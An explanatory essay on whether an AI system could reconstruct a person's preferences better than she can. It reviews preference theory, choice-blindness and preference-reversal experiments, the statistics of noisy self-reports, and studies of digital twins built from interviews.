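# Whether an AI could reconstruct a person's preferences better than the person can, and whose preferences they would be

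## What preferences are and what reconstructing them would mean

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Economists use preferences to explain what people buy, some philosophers use them to define what makes a life go well, and engineers use them to train AI systems. All three groups face the difficulty that people may give inconsistent answers when asked the same question twice or in different words. A learning system with enough data about someone might give a more consistent account of their preferences than they can. A reconstruction of a person's preferences is a full account of this kind, including choices the person has never faced.

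The idea of reconstructing preferences fits naturally into AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the field's dominant practice mistakenly treats preferences as an adequate representation of those values. But even someone who accepts that practice has to settle what a preference is, and what would make a machine's account of a person's preferences better than the person's own.

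### Preference and its neighbours

Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, distinguishes four meanings of "preference". A dog that prefers ground beef to dry food enjoys the beef more. A politician who prefers one health policy to another judges it superior, regardless of what she enjoys. Admission rules that give "racial preferences" favour some applicants, without anyone having to like or rank them. A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad is asking which she will choose. Hausman, a philosopher of economics, argues that economists mostly use, and should use, the politician's sense, in which a preference is a comparative judgement that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) starts from a similar definition of preferences as subjective comparative evaluations.

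A preference is an attitude and a choice is an act, so a person can have one without the other. Someone can prefer one lottery prize to another though nobody lets her pick, and a diner who wrongly believes that the fish has run out will order the stew without preferring it. Desire differs from preference because it needs only one object. Wanting a holiday doesn't settle whether someone prefers it to a new boiler. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences out of their values and reasons. On this view, a woman who values loyalty may have no preference between two employers until she has worked out what loyalty implies for each.

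Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her. What she prefers can differ from what is good for her, either because she has her facts wrong or because she cares about something other than her own good. She may want justice for strangers, for example, or want to keep a promise to her own disadvantage. So a system could find out what is good for her without finding out what she prefers.

### What people say and what they choose

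A stated preference is what a person says she prefers. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices, assuming that people choose what they prefer. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice and dropping mental states altogether. Economists have mostly not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though they still derive preference orderings from observed choices.

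The simplest way to do so counts X as at least as good as Y if the person ever picks X from a set that also contains Y. This rule fails in the encyclopedia's example of a dinner guest called Erna. Offered the last apple in the bowl or nothing, she politely takes nothing, but she would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Under the rule, these two choices imply that she is indifferent between an apple and no apple. She actually wants the apple but doesn't want to take the last piece of fruit.

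Both what people say and what they choose can misrepresent their preferences. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) note that people may report that relationships matter more to them than income and then choose the higher-paying job over the more fulfilling one. They think the choice can mislead too, since limited self-control and inattention also make what people do differ from what they prefer. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong likewise held that both sources can be wrong, in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). He said that statements fail when people have strong incentives not to tell the truth, and that choices fail because people reason within limits that observers model badly.

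How far a system may overrule a person's answer depends on what kind of evidence the answer is. The encyclopedia describes two readings. On the first, an answer is a piece of behaviour like a purchase or a click, so enough other behaviour can outweigh it. On the second, it is an introspective report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, and clicks, however many, are not quite the same kind of evidence. Much of the disagreement about reconstruction is over which reading to accept.

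### Completeness and transitivity

Theorists usually require a consistent set of preferences to meet two conditions. One is completeness, which means that for any two options, the person prefers one, prefers the other, or is indifferent between them. Ordinary preferences constantly and harmlessly fail to meet this condition. For example, a customer who knows she wants pistachio more than any of the other four ice creams on offer doesn't need to rank those four.

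Some gaps in a person's preferences would close in only one way if the person learned more or thought harder. Others could close in several ways, and nothing yet settles which. Some may not close at all. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. A system can discover a missing preference only when the gap can close in just one way, and in the other cases it would be inventing one, though perhaps sensibly.

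Transitivity requires that someone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. Armstrong's example of intransitive preferences is a diner who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and then maple pie for the original mousse. The classic argument that such preferences are irrational is the "money pump". A stamp collector with circular preferences pays 10 cents for each swap, and after three swaps she has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. The argument works only if she keeps paying regardless of her earlier swaps, and Armstrong observes that real people notice the circle and stop. This weakens the money pump as a prediction, but it doesn't help the collector decide which stamp to keep, since for each of the three she prefers another.

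Even a careful person's preferences can form a circle when a different feature decides each comparison. Suppose Ana has three job offers: one in the city, one in research and one in her home town. She compares them two at a time and says how strong each preference is.

- She prefers the city job to the research job, with strength 3.
- She prefers the research job to the home-town job, with strength 1.
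- She prefers the home-town job to the city job, with strength 1.

Each answer could be reasonable on its own. Perhaps she chooses between city and research based on pay, between research and home town based on how interesting the work is, and between home town and city based on her family. But together the answers form a circle, and she can accept only one offer.

### How a system learns preferences

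Preference learning means inferring a person's preferences from data. The Stanford textbook *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) covers learning from choices between two options, decisions to accept or reject a single option, and lists. Other usable data include writing, ratings and answers in conversation.

To these data the system fits a utility function, which gives each option a number, higher for options the person likes more. It also needs a rule that connects the numbers with behaviour, because people do not pick the higher-numbered option every time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the most common rule in AI, Boltzmann rationality, on which the probability of a choice is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two options A and B with utilities u(A) and u(B) this comes to

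P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

where β measures how reliably the person follows her own utilities. If A is one unit better than B, a β of 0 makes the choice a coin toss, a β of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a β of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting then means searching for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook's *Conclusion* traces to a 1952 method for ranking chess players and presents as the mathematical backbone of modern preference learning.

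The system produces a score for every option. If it describes options by their features, such as salary, hours and distance from family, it can also score jobs the person has never heard of, which makes the result a reconstruction rather than just a record of past answers.

Because numbers can always be put in order, a model that assigns one to each option produces a complete and transitive ranking whatever Ana tells it, and treats the answers that do not fit as noise. The ranking's consistency therefore comes from the form of the model and is not evidence that Ana's own preferences are consistent. A digital twin, meaning a language model given data about one real person so that it answers as that person would, has no explicit utility function, so nothing guarantees that its answers will be consistent. It may reproduce Ana's circular preferences or produce new ones.

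### Three meanings of "better"

"Better" could mean that the system's account predicts Ana's answers and choices more accurately than she does, that it contains fewer contradictions than her own account, or that it is closer to what she would accept on reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom the encyclopedia quotes, gives a demanding version of this last standard: the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation, with all the relevant information, in a calm mood and without errors of reasoning.

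Ana's three comparisons of the job offers form a circle, so any single ranking of the jobs must contradict at least one of them. If she would give the same answers again tomorrow, a system that forecasts all three correctly must reproduce the circle, so it cannot also be consistent.

Consistency is also very easy to achieve. Armstrong points out that completely flat preferences, or very simple ones, readily agree with one another and with a person's views about what to prefer. A system could report without contradiction that Ana is indifferent between all jobs, all cities and all desserts, but the report would be useless for predicting her choices, and she would presumably reject it. Having few contradictions counts in an account's favor only if the account keeps most of what the person cares about.

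Forecasting and reflective acceptance diverge over unwanted habits. Suppose Ana watches videos until one in the morning on most nights and wishes she didn't. A system that queues up the next video at midnight has predicted her behaviour correctly but served a preference she rejects. *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (2026) warns that treating predicted behaviour as an endorsed objective could reinforce habits the user wants to change. An account on which Ana prefers to be asleep by eleven would predict her behaviour poorly, but it might be the one she would accept on reflection.

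Some of the three standards are easier to check than others. Researchers can score forecasts against later answers and count contradictions. But according to the encyclopedia, there seems to be no easy way to work out a person's ideally considered preferences from their actual preferences and circumstances. Evidence will probably accumulate on forecasting and consistency, and people will probably cite it in support of reflective acceptance.

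### The argument for reconstruction

The case that a system could state a person's preferences better than she can runs as follows.

1. People have limited and inconsistent access to what they prefer.
2. A learning system can use more data about them than they can, and apply it more evenly.
3. The system computes its output from the person's own attitudes.
4. So the output can be a better statement of that person's preferences than the one she would give.

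Premise 1 requires a preference that existed before anyone asked, since nobody can have poor access to something that does not exist. Evidence that people report their preferences unreliably is not enough to establish this. Some researchers hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked, influenced by the question's context and framing. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that the process of deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them." Armstrong similarly holds that people have no preference yet about a situation they have never considered, and that the one they form depends partly on the order in which they receive the information. Where this is right, people who answer inconsistently are not misreading an inner ranking. The premise seems safest for familiar options and weakest for the unfamiliar ones that a reconstruction is supposed to add.

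The "more data" in premise 2 has to be data about preferences rather than habits or mistakes. The person also has some data that the system lacks, because she knows parts of her present experience firsthand and the system must infer them. "More evenly" is an improvement only if the unevenness was noise. Erna's choices look erratic to anyone who doesn't know the rule about the last piece of fruit, and a system that smoothed them out would be treating her politeness as error. The premise therefore depends on having a way to tell errors from responses to context.

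Premise 3 makes the result hers, and good forecasts do not establish it. Abdel Haq and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, and a broadly representative sample of Americans to read two life stories and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. Their analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another respondent's choice between the same two stories did, even though the model had no data about that person. Part of this advantage could come from the model's answers being less noisy than any one human's, but the researchers also estimate that the model identified the majority preference in roughly 86 to 92 percent of the pairs. They say they cannot establish the preferences of specific individuals. A system can evidently forecast a person's choices fairly well from what people in general like.

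For premise 3 to hold, the output has to depend on Ana's own attitudes, so that the system would have returned something different if they had been different. This dependence is probably a matter of degree. Where the system lacks data about her, it fills the gaps with other people's data or its designers' assumptions, and those parts of the output are her preferences only if they happen to match her attitudes.

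The conclusion follows only if "better" means the same thing throughout the argument. Unreliable self-reports and large amounts of data support a claim about forecasting, and perhaps one about consistency. People who find the conclusion exciting or alarming usually take it to be about what the person really wants. That is closer to reflective acceptance, which the premises don't support without further argument. The conclusion also doesn't give anyone the right to act for the person. A system might describe Ana's preferences better than she does and still have no right to accept a job for her.

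Armstrong wants to build such a synthesis, but he told the Future of Life Institute that he expects humans in general to reject one whatever it contains, largely because a computer produced it and handed it to them. He regards this reluctance as a perfectly respectable meta-preference (a preference about which preferences to have, or how much weight they should get) and says he has no way of capturing it in his method. Someone who refuses at first might accept the synthesis after reflection. But someone who objects on principle to receiving her preferences from a machine may well keep objecting however long she thinks about it, and then the reconstruction fails the standard of reflective acceptance even if it gets every individual comparison right.

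## How a model of a person can be more consistent than the person

The argument for reconstruction assumes that people have limited and inconsistent access to their preferences. Psychologists have gathered a lot of evidence since the 1970s that seems to support this, but much of it is about whether people know why they chose something. A person can be wrong about her reasons and still be right about what she prefers.

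### Explaining one's own choices

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson asked in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) whether people can say what influenced them. In one study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

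People also made the opposite mistake. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a harrowing scene from a John Updike novel. Some copies left out a description of a messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the scene's impact.

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for their reasons apply a general theory about what usually causes such reactions, rather than observing their own minds at work. The best evidence comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a job applicant's file. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated the applicant and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed the influence of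 each fact from a short description of it.

The readers' accounts of what affected how much they liked the applicant correlated at −0.31 with the real effects, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Their accounts of what affected how intelligent they thought her correlated at 0.94, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because the observers' accounts correlated at 0.98. Across the four ratings, readers' and observers' accounts correlated with each other at between 0.77 and 0.99. If a stranger with ordinary assumptions about people can explain a judgement as well as the person who made it, a machine with the same assumptions probably can too, without any data about that person.

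Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, although their own guesses about those influences turned out no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A participant who named some other cause may have been right that it mattered more than the one being tested.

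They also separated the process behind a judgement from its content, and accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. A reader who knows that she likes the applicant but not why can still report her preference, so these experiments support the premise less than their fame suggests. Wrong explanations can still make a reconstruction inaccurate if the system relies on them. Suppose Ana says that she prefers the city job to the research job because of the pay, and a system then uses pay to score jobs she has never seen. If she had a different reason, the system will score the new jobs wrongly even though she reported her original preference correctly.

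### Accepting a choice one did not make

Later experiments tested whether people notice when they are given the option they rejected. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

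Participants noticed the switch immediately in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Even if every later sign of suspicion is counted, they caught no more than 26%. People with unlimited time to choose noticed more switches than those with two or five seconds, but even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, they immediately caught at most 27%. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

Participants explained their choice of the switched faces as confidently, emotionally and in as much detail as their choice of faces they had really chosen. Some explanations cited features that only the rejected face had. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who was not smiling in the photograph now in front of them. So at least some participants kept a trace of their first preference. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall,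 Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents the method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. Its advantage over their stocking study is that researchers can identify a particular person who explains a choice she did not make. In the stocking study, the effect of position showed up only in the totals, so nobody could tell which shoppers it had influenced.

Few people care much which of two strangers is more attractive, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, adapted the experiment to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a scale from 1 to 9. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. When a participant turned the page,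 a slip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who had agreed that the state should not monitor e-mail now appeared to have agreed that it should. The experimenter then asked participants to read out and explain some of their answers, including two of the reversed ones.

Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged that 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had stated moments earlier. The undetected reversals moved the participant's answer by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when the original rating was at the extreme of the scale, almost a third of reversals went unnoticed. People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.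 Politically active participants did notice more often when the statements concerned current issues, which suggests that having thought about a particular question helps people notice a reversal more than general conviction does.

Hall and colleagues gave participants several chances afterwards to say they had noticed the change. They argue that these questions would, if anything, have led people to claim detections they had not made, which makes it less likely that participants noticed the change and went along with it out of politeness. It is harder to rule out that participants trusted the form over their memory. A person who sees her own mark beside a statement has some evidence that she agrees with it, and she may look for reasons on that basis. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) report in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that choice blindness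 has since been found in a variety of domains, and that people sometimes like the swapped option more a few seconds later.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

People can also contradict themselves without being tricked. In *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic reported three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. Each student chose between two bets, one with a better chance of winning and one with a bigger prize, and later put a price on each bet separately. Students who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

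In an invented example, one bet offers a 90% chance of $4 and the other a 20% chance of $20. A student picks the first. Asked for the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he says $3.50 for the first and $6 for the second. His prices rank the bets in the opposite order from his choice.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people reason differently when they price a bet than when they choose between bets. To price a bet, people start with the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the odds. They have no such starting point when choosing between bets, so the size of the prize dominates their prices but not their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic add that this need not be called irrational, though it counts against expected utility theory as a description of how people decide.

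Economists had reason to resist the result, since their standard theory assumes that a single ranking determines both choices and prices. David Grether and Charles Plott's *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Collins and James (2015), the reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes to the method, though Cox and Grether made them less frequent in 1996.

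Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, conclude that circular preferences, like Ana's among job offers, cannot adequately explain reversals. They mainly attribute reversals to a failure of "procedure invariance", the assumption that two equivalent ways of asking for a preference will produce the same ranking. In particular, people set high prices on bets with a small chance of a large prize. Tversky and colleagues attribute this to prices and prizes both being sums of money, which leads people to give the prize more weight when pricing bets than when choosing between them. A person's choices could therefore form one consistent ranking and her prices another.

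### Misreported or constructed

These experiments have two possible interpretations. One is that each person has a settled preference, and the pricing task or the altered form interferes with her report of it. The other is that she constructs a preference when someone asks.

The stockings study fits the second reading well. The four pairs were identical, so shoppers probably had no settled preference about their quality to misreport. The evidence from the faces study is more mixed, because some of the explanations people gave still fitted their original choice.

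Hall and colleagues find it hard to accept that a moral attitude is real only if its holder notices when it has been reversed, since this would imply that half of the Swedish population has no articulate view on the most visible moral issues of the day. Participants often defended the reversed positions convincingly, so anyone who blamed the rating scale for missing their true attitudes would have to persuade the participants too. Hall and colleagues leave open whether people store their moral attitudes or create them in context. They also mention a kinder interpretation, that the reversals reveal an openness to change that is otherwise hard to see.

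They also point out that you can't tell much about how stable an attitude is from whether it is stored or created. A person who constructs her preference in the same way each time will give the same answer each time, so high retest agreement (how often someone gives the same answer when asked again later) doesn't prove that a preference is settled. Disagreement between two methods doesn't prove that there is no settled preference either, because one of the methods might be bad at measuring it.

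If the student has a settled preference for the safer bet, a system could identify it even when the prices he names don't reflect it. If he instead constructs the preference each time, a system could still forecast his choices and prices, perhaps very accurately. But there may be no further fact about which bet he prefers, and a system that named one would be deciding for him.

Neither reading is likely to be right about everything. The experiments mostly use gambles, stockings and strangers' faces, which few people have had reason to form a settled view about, so it would be rash to conclude that lifelong preferences are equally fluid. The moral survey is more worrying because it covered issues that participants had very likely heard about.

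### The argument from noise

If the first reading is right, people have settled preferences but report them with some random error. In that case, a model can predict a person's next answer better than her last answer does, for a purely statistical reason.

Say that Ana rates a long list of jobs, and rates the same list again a month later. Each rating is the sum of a stable part S, which is what she really thinks of that job, and an error E, which is different each time:

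rating = S + E

Assume that the errors are unrelated to S and to each other, and that they are equally large on both occasions. The two sets of ratings then resemble each other only because they share S. The correlation between them, called the retest correlation r, equals the share of the variation in her ratings that comes from the stable part:

r = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(E))

Now imagine a perfect model of the stable part, which outputs S for every job. Her next ratings contain fresh errors that no model could foresee, but the model adds no errors of its own. Its output correlates with her next ratings at

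Var(S) / (SD(S) × SD(rating)) = SD(S) / SD(rating) = √r

where SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. Because r lies between 0 and 1, √r is larger than r. If the retest correlation is 0.44, the perfect model reaches 0.66. If it is 0.79, the model reaches 0.89. The last answer forecasts less well because it contains one error while the next answer contains another, whereas the model faces only the second. The same algebra applies when many people answer one question. On survey questions with ordered answers, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, found a two-week retest correlation of 0.76, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 0.87.

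The result is weaker evidence for the model's advantage than it looks. Ana could get much of the same benefit by rating each job several times and averaging the ratings, because her errors would partly cancel out. With a retest correlation of 0.44, the average of four past ratings correlates with the next one at about 0.58, and the average of ten at about 0.62. The study also compares the model's prediction with her last answer, not with her best forecast of her next one. If someone asked her how she usually feels about a job, she might well allow for being tired today.

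A real model also captures the stable part of Ana's ratings imperfectly. If its output correlates with that part at q, and its errors are unrelated to hers, its output correlates with her next rating at q × √r. It predicts her next rating better than her last one does only if q is larger than √r. This means q must exceed 0.66 when the retest correlation is 0.44, and 0.89 when it is 0.79. A model can therefore outperform a person's last answer more easily when that person's answers are less consistent.

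The calculated ceiling depends mostly on the assumptions behind it. If Ana remembers her first ratings and repeats them, she repeats their errors as well. The retest correlation then overstates how much of her answer is stable, and the ceiling is too high.

Preference reversals violate the assumption about errors in a different way. The student might always choose the safer bet but always put a higher price on the other one. A model fitted to his choices would predict those choices perfectly, and a model fitted to his prices would predict those prices perfectly, but the two models would rank the bets in opposite orders. More data of either kind would not help, because his answers contain no random errors to average out.

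The argument also assumes that every departure from the stable part is an error. Suppose Ana rates the home-town job 4 out of 10 in January and 8 in June, after her father falls ill. A model that treats the two ratings as noisy readings of one stable opinion will settle on about 6, which wasn't her opinion in either month. The formula cannot distinguish a change of mind from a slip, since both lower the retest correlation. Preferences that vary with context raise the same problem, as with Erna and the last apple.

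### Models that outperform the judges they copy

Psychologists have a practical version of the argument from noise, called judgemental bootstrapping. A researcher records a judge's past decisions along with the information the judge had, and fits a formula that gives each piece of information a fixed weight. The researcher then uses the formula in the judge's place.

Researchers first used such formulas to test self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review of studies in which clinical psychologists diagnosed patients from personality test scores, and stockbrokers rated shares on indicators such as growth potential and earnings. The researchers asked these experts how much they relied on each factor, and the review found "serious discrepancies" between their answers and the fitted weights. Nisbett and Wilson were surprised that the two sets of weights corresponded at all, and suggested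 that the experts were reciting rules from their training.

Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes also scored the formulas against actual outcomes. In a 1970 study of clinical psychologists, Goldberg found that the formula fitted to a clinician's own diagnoses was usually more accurate than the clinician. Dawes reported a similar result for a university's graduate admissions in 1971. The formulas took their weights from the judges' own decisions, so their advantage came from applying those weights the same way to every case. In a large 2008 meta-analysis, Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth examined when replacing a judge with such a formula improves accuracy.

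An example using the noise model shows how large the gain might be. Suppose the judge's underlying rule correlates with the true outcome at 0.5, and her retest correlation is 0.64. Her judgements then correlate with the outcome at 0.5 × √0.64, which is 0.4. A formula that recovers her rule exactly would correlate with the outcome at 0.5. This assumes that the formula captures everything useful in her thinking. If she notices things it leaves out, her judgements may predict the outcome better than the formula does.

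A formula can outperform a judge without capturing what the judge was trying to do. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that even formulas with random weights could outperform judges, provided each weight had the right sign. In 2020 Martin Yu and Nathan Kuncel compared random weights with expert assessments of job candidates, and the random weights again did well. A formula with random weights contains almost nothing of the individual judge, so much of the gain must come from consistency alone.

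Random weights can do well because the features that people weigh often go together. Suppose Ana gives pay three times the weight of interest, and a system does the reverse. If better-paid jobs also tend to be more interesting, with a correlation of 0.5, the system's scores still correlate with hers at about 0.85. If pay and interest are unrelated, the figure falls to 0.6. A system that had her priorities backwards could therefore look accurate on ordinary jobs. It would badly misjudge a job that pays very well but bores her, and she may want advice about exactly that kind of job.

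Bootstrapping is also an awkward model for preferences because its success is judged against an outside fact, such as whether a patient has an illness or how well a student does. A clinician's departures from her own rule count as errors because, on average, they made her diagnoses worse. Goldberg's formulas predicted patients' diagnoses better than the clinicians did, but that doesn't imply that they described the clinicians better than the clinicians could describe themselves. When Ana departs from a formula fitted to her past job choices, researchers have no comparable outcome to check her choice against. She may have been careless, or she may have noticed that the manager was rude at the interview, which the formula doesn't take into account. Researchers can compare the formula with more of her answers, but that only tests how well it predicts them.

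### Consistent recommendations from another ranking

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) formally models the gap between being consistent and being right about someone. In the model, an AI agent recommends one option from each menu a user faces. The agent has a ranking of all the options, but it may misinterpret the menu by overlooking an option that is on it or considering one that isn't. The only requirement is that its misinterpretations respect inclusion, meaning that if a larger menu contains every option on a smaller one, the agent considers for the larger menu everything it considers for the smaller one.

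This requirement lets an observer infer part of the agent's ranking. Suppose the agent recommends stew from a small menu and fish from a larger menu that contains the small one. It must have considered stew both times, so it ranks fish above stew. Kops and Tsakas prove that some ranking and some interpretation of menus can account for all the agent's recommendations if and only if these inferences never form a cycle.

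That condition makes no reference to the user. In an example from Kops and Tsakas, the user has a definite ranking of three options, say fish, then stew, then salad. The agent's recommendations pass the test but show only that it ranks fish above stew. Salad could be first, second or last in its ranking. They add that an agent's recommendations may all agree with the user's preferences even though its underlying ranking is different. The difference might become apparent only later, for instance if retraining changed how the agent interprets menus.

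The reverse can also happen. In another of their examples, which the same dishes can illustrate, the agent has exactly the user's ranking but confuses the options. It mistakes fish for stew, stew for salad, and salad for fish. Offered fish or stew, it thinks the choice is between stew and salad and recommends stew, although both the agent and the user rank fish first. Offered stew or salad, it recommends fish, which was not offered.

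Economists have a stricter standard of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference. It requires that if an agent ever picks fish when stew is available, it never picks stew when fish is available. Kops and Tsakas show that an agent whose recommendations satisfy this axiom behaves as though it interprets every menu correctly, and that an observer who sees enough of its recommendations can recover its whole ranking. The observer can therefore check the ranking, but it isn't necessarily the user's. Three dishes have six possible strict rankings, and ten dishes have more than 3.6 million. An agent that follows any one of them satisfies the axiom, even if it always recommends what the user likes least.

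To check whether the agent's ranking is right, someone has to compare it with the user's own. Kops and Tsakas assume that the user has a clear ranking, but Ana's preferences among her three job offers form a circle, so she has no ranking to compare with the agent's.

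## How accurately current AI systems predict an individual

Researchers can test a system's account of a person by asking it questions that the person has answered and the system has not seen. Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell made an early claim of success in *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015). They used people's Facebook Likes to predict their personality scores, and did so more accurately than the people's friends. But the scores came from a questionnaire that people had filled in about themselves, so the test could not show whether the computer judged them better than they judged themselves.

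Researchers have since moved from predicting a few traits to building digital twins that can answer questions on almost any subject. The twins' accuracy depends heavily on which questions researchers ask and how they score the answers.

### Twins built from two-hour interviews

In 2024 Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. It asked first for their life story, then about family, work, money, health, politics and what they valued most. The participants then answered a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

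The first version of the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o to build the twins. The revised version uses Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5. For each question, the researchers gave the model material about one participant and told it to answer as that person would. If the material included survey answers, they removed the one the model had to predict. They also compared every survey question with every interview question and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped, which left 150.

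| Source of the prediction | Share of survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants | 72.6% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B trained on other participants | 75.2% |
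| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on a participant's age, sex, race and politics were barely more accurate than giving everyone the most common answer. Adding both the interview and the survey answers raised accuracy by another 12 points. Decision trees, a much older statistical technique, did about as well without the interview, but they had to be trained on other participants' answers to the very question they were predicting. Qwen3.5-27B, a model anyone can download, was also trained on such answers. With the same training but only demographic information about each participant, it reached 62.2%, so most of its success came from the additional information about the individual.

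A fifth of each two-hour interview was enough for most of the benefit. When the researchers randomly deleted the other 80%, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. They estimate that the full interview contains the answers to about 10% of the survey questions and gives some basis for inferring the answers to another 40%. For the other half, the model presumably relies on what it has learned about people in general.

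The argument for reconstruction requires the output to depend on the person's own attitudes, and Park and colleagues have some evidence on this. They ran the model with no information about anyone to get its default answers. Twins given only demographic information agreed with these default answers 75% of the time and with the real participant 61% of the time. Twins given interviews and survey answers agreed with the default 64% of the time and with the participant 73% of the time. The twins given more information therefore do reflect the individual, but their 64% agreement with the default suggests that much of their output might have been the same for anyone.

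For 200 participants, the researchers also asked the model how probable each answer was. The probabilities it gave were close to how often the answers were right, so in principle Ana's twin could flag which of its answers about her are mostly guesswork.

### What "85% accurate" means

The first version of the Stanford study is often cited for a figure of 85%. This is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answers when retested, not the share of answers the twins got right. If a person repeats 80 of her 100 answers two weeks later, and her twin matches 68 of the original 100, the twin scores 85%.

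On the same scale, Opus 5.5 scores 92% when given interviews and survey answers. Predictions from demographics alone score 77%, and predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone scores about 75%. Much of a high score therefore requires no knowledge of the individual.

A score of 100% isn't the maximum either. Suppose Ana agrees with a statement on four days out of five, at random. Her answers on two different days match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a system that always predicts "agree" is right 80% of the time, so it scores 118% (80/68). A score above 100% would be a sign that a twin predicts someone's answer better than her own previous answer does.

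On average, the Stanford twins matched participants' original answers less often than the participants themselves did when they answered again later. The participants matched their original answers 79.5% of the time, and the best Opus 5.5 twins did so 72.8% of the time. Park and colleagues also scored the twins against the later answers and report that the different types of twin still ranked in the same order.

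A breakdown of the older GPT-4o results by question contains a few ratios above 100%, mostly for facts. The ratio was 105% for whether the participant's mother had worked while the participant was growing up, and 102% for marital status. The interviewer had asked about both. A person who gives two different answers about whether her mother worked has probably misremembered or clicked the wrong box, and a system with the interview transcript can avoid that error. Attitudes are harder to predict. The same twins correctly predicted participants' views on whether the government spends too much or too little on space exploration only a third of the time, for a ratio of 45%.

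According to the argument from noise, a model can improve on erratic answers more easily than on consistent ones, but erratic answers may also give it less to learn from. In the Stanford data, participants without a high school diploma and those with household incomes under $10,000 changed their answers most, and the twins predicted them least accurately.

### Choices with money at stake

The economic games measured what participants did rather than what they said. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much money to share with someone else. In the trust game, one player sends money to another, the researchers triple it, and the recipient decides how much to return.

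Rich personal data did not help here. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins given demographics and 0.29 for twins given interviews and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The specially trained Qwen model reduced the error to 0.24, but it did so by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

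The twins were also poor at telling generous participants from less generous ones. Within each game, the correlation between the twins' choices and the participants' averaged 0.11, compared with 0.44 between the participants' original and repeat choices. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves and the values they express, but miss how these turn into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a twin built from what Ana says has the weaknesses of stated preferences, even if her interview is long.

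### Repeating an answer and getting it right

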